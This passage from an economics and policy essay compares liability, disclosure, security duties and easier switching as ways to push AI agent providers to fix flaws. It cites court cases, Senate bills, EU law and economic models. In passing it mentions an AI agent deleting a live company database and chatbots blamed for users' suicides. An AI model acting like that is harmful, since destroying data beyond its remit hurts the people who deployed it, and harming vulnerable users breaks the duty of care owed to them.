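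American law relies on general rules about negligence and defective products, which courts are only beginning to apply to AI. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother to sue Character.AI, whose chatbot she blamed for her son's suicide, and treated the app as a product for her claims about its design. The companies involved agreed to settle in January 2026. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who had confided in ChatGPT before his suicide, sued OpenAI on similar grounds in August 2025. American courts are much less willing to award damages for purely financial losses than for deaths like these, so a business whose agent deletes a database usually has to rely on its contract, which the provider probably wrote.

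Two Senate bills from 2025 would change AI developers' liability in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act, by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would restrict contract terms that waive developers' responsibility and let people sue them under a federal product liability law. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors that professionals make with their AI, if the developers publish information about how the models work. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

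### Liability compared with security standards

In "Who Should Be Responsible for Software Security?" (2011), the economists Terrence August and Tunay Tunca used a model of a software vendor to compare three policies: making the vendor liable for users' losses from attacks, making it pay users' costs of installing patches, and requiring it to meet a government security standard.

In the short run, making the vendor pay for losses didn't leave society better off. In the long run, when the vendor could invest in safer software, the result depended on how often attackers struck before a patch existed. If such attacks were rare, liability for losses could increase both the vendor's investment and total welfare, though a security standard could do better than liability for either losses or patching costs. If they were common, liability for losses didn't help, and the most effective policy was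 to make the vendor pay part of users' patching costs, as long as those costs weren't too high.

Prompt injection has no complete patch, so it is closer to the case in which attacks come before the patch. August and Tunca's results therefore suggest that making the provider pay for losses would do little about it. Liability looks more promising for failures that a provider can prevent fairly reliably, such as an agent deleting a live database, though a security standard might work better.

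The comparison isn't exact, because in their model users decide whether to install patches, and compensation can make them less careful about it. Users of a hosted agent have no patches to install. This removes a main objection to liability, but it also rules out the policy that worked best in the model when early attacks were common. Users can still be careless in other ways, such as by giving the agent access to everything they own.

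### Dividing the blame between provider and deployer

When a deployer builds a service on someone else's model, a court or lawmaker has to decide which firm is liable for harm. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its website chatbot gave him wrong advice about a refund. In the Character.AI case, the judge also let claims against Google continue, partly on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the product. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the same problem in Europe with Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament.

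Tsoy's model suggests that the division of liability between provider and deployer may not matter. If a deployer expects to pay $1,000 a year for accidents and a new law moves $400 of that to the provider, the provider raises its fee by $400. Both firms earn what they earned before and do the same amount of safety training. In the model, total liability is what matters. If accidents cost the firms twice as much, each deployer's target rises from 100 examples to about 141. But if training can't prevent most of the accidents, extra liability can weaken the incentive to invest by shrinking the firms' profits.

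In practice, how liability is divided probably does matter. Tsoy assumes that the provider negotiates with each deployer over both the fee and the deployer's training, and that both know the risks. A provider with thousands of small deployers offers them all the same contract, which may put most of the risk on them even though they can't easily judge how large it is. A deployer with $1 million in assets can't pay a $40 million claim, so part of the harm would go uncompensated. Under the EU directive, a victim can generally claim in full from either the maker of the product or the maker of a defective component, which avoids this problem as long as a court accepts that the model was a component.

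Liability is also weak when harm is spread thinly. In the base example, a million customers suffer $25 million in total harm, or $25 each, and almost nobody will sue over that amount. Group lawsuits help, but only if the victims can discover that the same flaw harmed them.

### Easier switching

Easier switching directly reduces lock-in by raising d, the share of customers who would leave. If d rises from 1% back to 4%, the provider stands to lose $24 million, so it makes the $10 million fix. Switching rules probably also lower V, the value of each customer, since a provider can't charge as much when its customers can leave. At a 4% departure rate, V could fall by more than half and the fix would still pay, as long as each customer was worth more than $250.

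The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives customers of cloud services a right to change provider. Notice periods can't exceed two months, and the move should normally take no more than 30 days. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for switching. An agent that a company rents as an online service probably counts as a cloud service, though the law doesn't mention agents.

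The customer can take the data it put in and the data its use produced, which should include conversations, files and instructions. An agent's memory is a harder case because the law excludes the provider's trade secrets. Notes that the agent wrote about a customer look like data the customer's use produced, but a provider could argue that the way its system stores and ranks them is a trade secret. Even a complete export might be of little use to a rival agent that organises its memory differently. Individual users also have a right under the GDPR to move personal data they provided, but regulators have generally interpreted this right to exclude what a company inferred about them.

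Permissions are even less portable. A user who has given an agent access to mail, a calendar and a bank has to grant that access again to a new agent. Letting an agent transfer its access to another company's agent would avoid this, but it would create an obvious target for attackers. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard that Anthropic released in 2024 for connecting AI systems to other software, reduces the work by letting a company reuse the same connections with a different agent. No law can transfer a user's skill with a particular agent, such as the skill that made Lemkin "Replit Fluent".

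The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the EU's largest platforms, could help people replace the assistant built into their phone. It requires Google and Apple to let competitors use many of the same phone features as their own services. In January 2026 the Commission began specifying how Google should give rival AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. The Act's list of regulated services includes virtual assistants, but by early 2026 the Commission had not designated any, so the Act's portability rules did not directly cover services such as ChatGPT.

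The best evidence on switching rules comes from telephones. In "Do Switching Costs Make Markets More or Less Competitive?" (2007), the economist Brian Viard found that AT&T and MCI cut their margins on the affected contracts when American businesses gained the right to keep their toll-free numbers in 1993. This evidence is about prices, and nobody seems to have tested whether portability makes products safer. People also may not switch even when it is easy. Britain has let people move their bank accounts within seven working days since 2013, but only about a million do so each year, out of tens of millions of account holders.

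### Whether more rivalry means more haste

Customers who can switch easily can leave over a flaw, but they can also leave for a rival that releases new features first. In the earlier racing example, a fix costs $10 million and delays the next release. If customers are free to move, the provider would lose $24 million in profit from those who leave over the flaw, or $18 million from those who leave over the delay. Suppose lock-in cuts both losses to a quarter. The table shows how much the provider saves by leaving the flaw unfixed.

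| | Customers locked in | Customers free to leave |
|---|---|---|
| All customers hear about the flaw | $8.5 million | $4 million |
| A quarter hear about it | $13 million | $22 million |

Easier switching brings the provider closer to fixing the flaw if everyone hears about it, but makes neglect more attractive if only a quarter do, because customers notice late features more readily than hidden flaws. The objection is therefore a good reason to combine switching rules with disclosure, though even the combination doesn't lead to a fix in this example. A security duty on both rivals would, because when both must make the same repair at the same time, neither wins customers from the other's delay and each pays only the $10 million.

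Tsoy finds that extra providers wouldn't change the amount of safety training, and the same holds for open models that anyone can run. This doesn't answer the objection, because training never delays a release in Tsoy's analysis.

### The remedies side by side

| Remedy | Change to the decision rule | Harms it reaches | What the regulator must know | Burden on small rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
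| Mandatory disclosure | Raises d by telling more customers | Mostly harm to customers, though outsiders who receive a notice can protect themselves | That a failure occurred | Low for each report, higher if many minor failures count |
| Security duties | Raise F and can put all sales in a market at risk | Harm to customers and outsiders | What level of security is adequate and whether a product meets it | High, because much of the cost is fixed |
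| Liability | Adds L, a share of the harm H | Harm to customers and outsiders, if the law recognises it and victims can prove it | Little in advance, but a court must establish the cause and the loss | Insurance costs, and one large claim can bankrupt them |
| Easier switching | Raises d but may lower V | Harm to customers only | Which data and connections must move, and in what form | Mixed, since they gain access to customers but may have to build export tools |

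### What each view implies

For people who blame lock-in, the natural remedy is easier switching, along with disclosure so that customers know when to leave. Easier switching would do the most good for coding agents and consumer assistants, where lock-in may still be growing. A company that drops only the assistant from its office suite still pays for the suite, so easier switching would do less there and a security duty makes more sense.

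People who trust size and reputation to keep providers careful would want less regulation. In their view, a provider with millions of profitable customers already has a reason to fix its flaws, though they would want customers to find out when it doesn't. They would be wary of rules that make switching easier, because these could shrink the profit margins that keep a provider careful. They would worry about small firms with little to lose, for which a modest minimum standard or compulsory insurance could substitute for reputation.

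The case for security duties and liability is strongest if providers leave agents unfixed because of rivalry and because the harm falls on outsiders. A duty that applies to every provider removes the advantage of skipping a fix, and liability gives providers a reason to consider harm to people like the executives in Lemkin's database. On this view, easier switching is at best a minor help, since outsiders have no subscription to switch.
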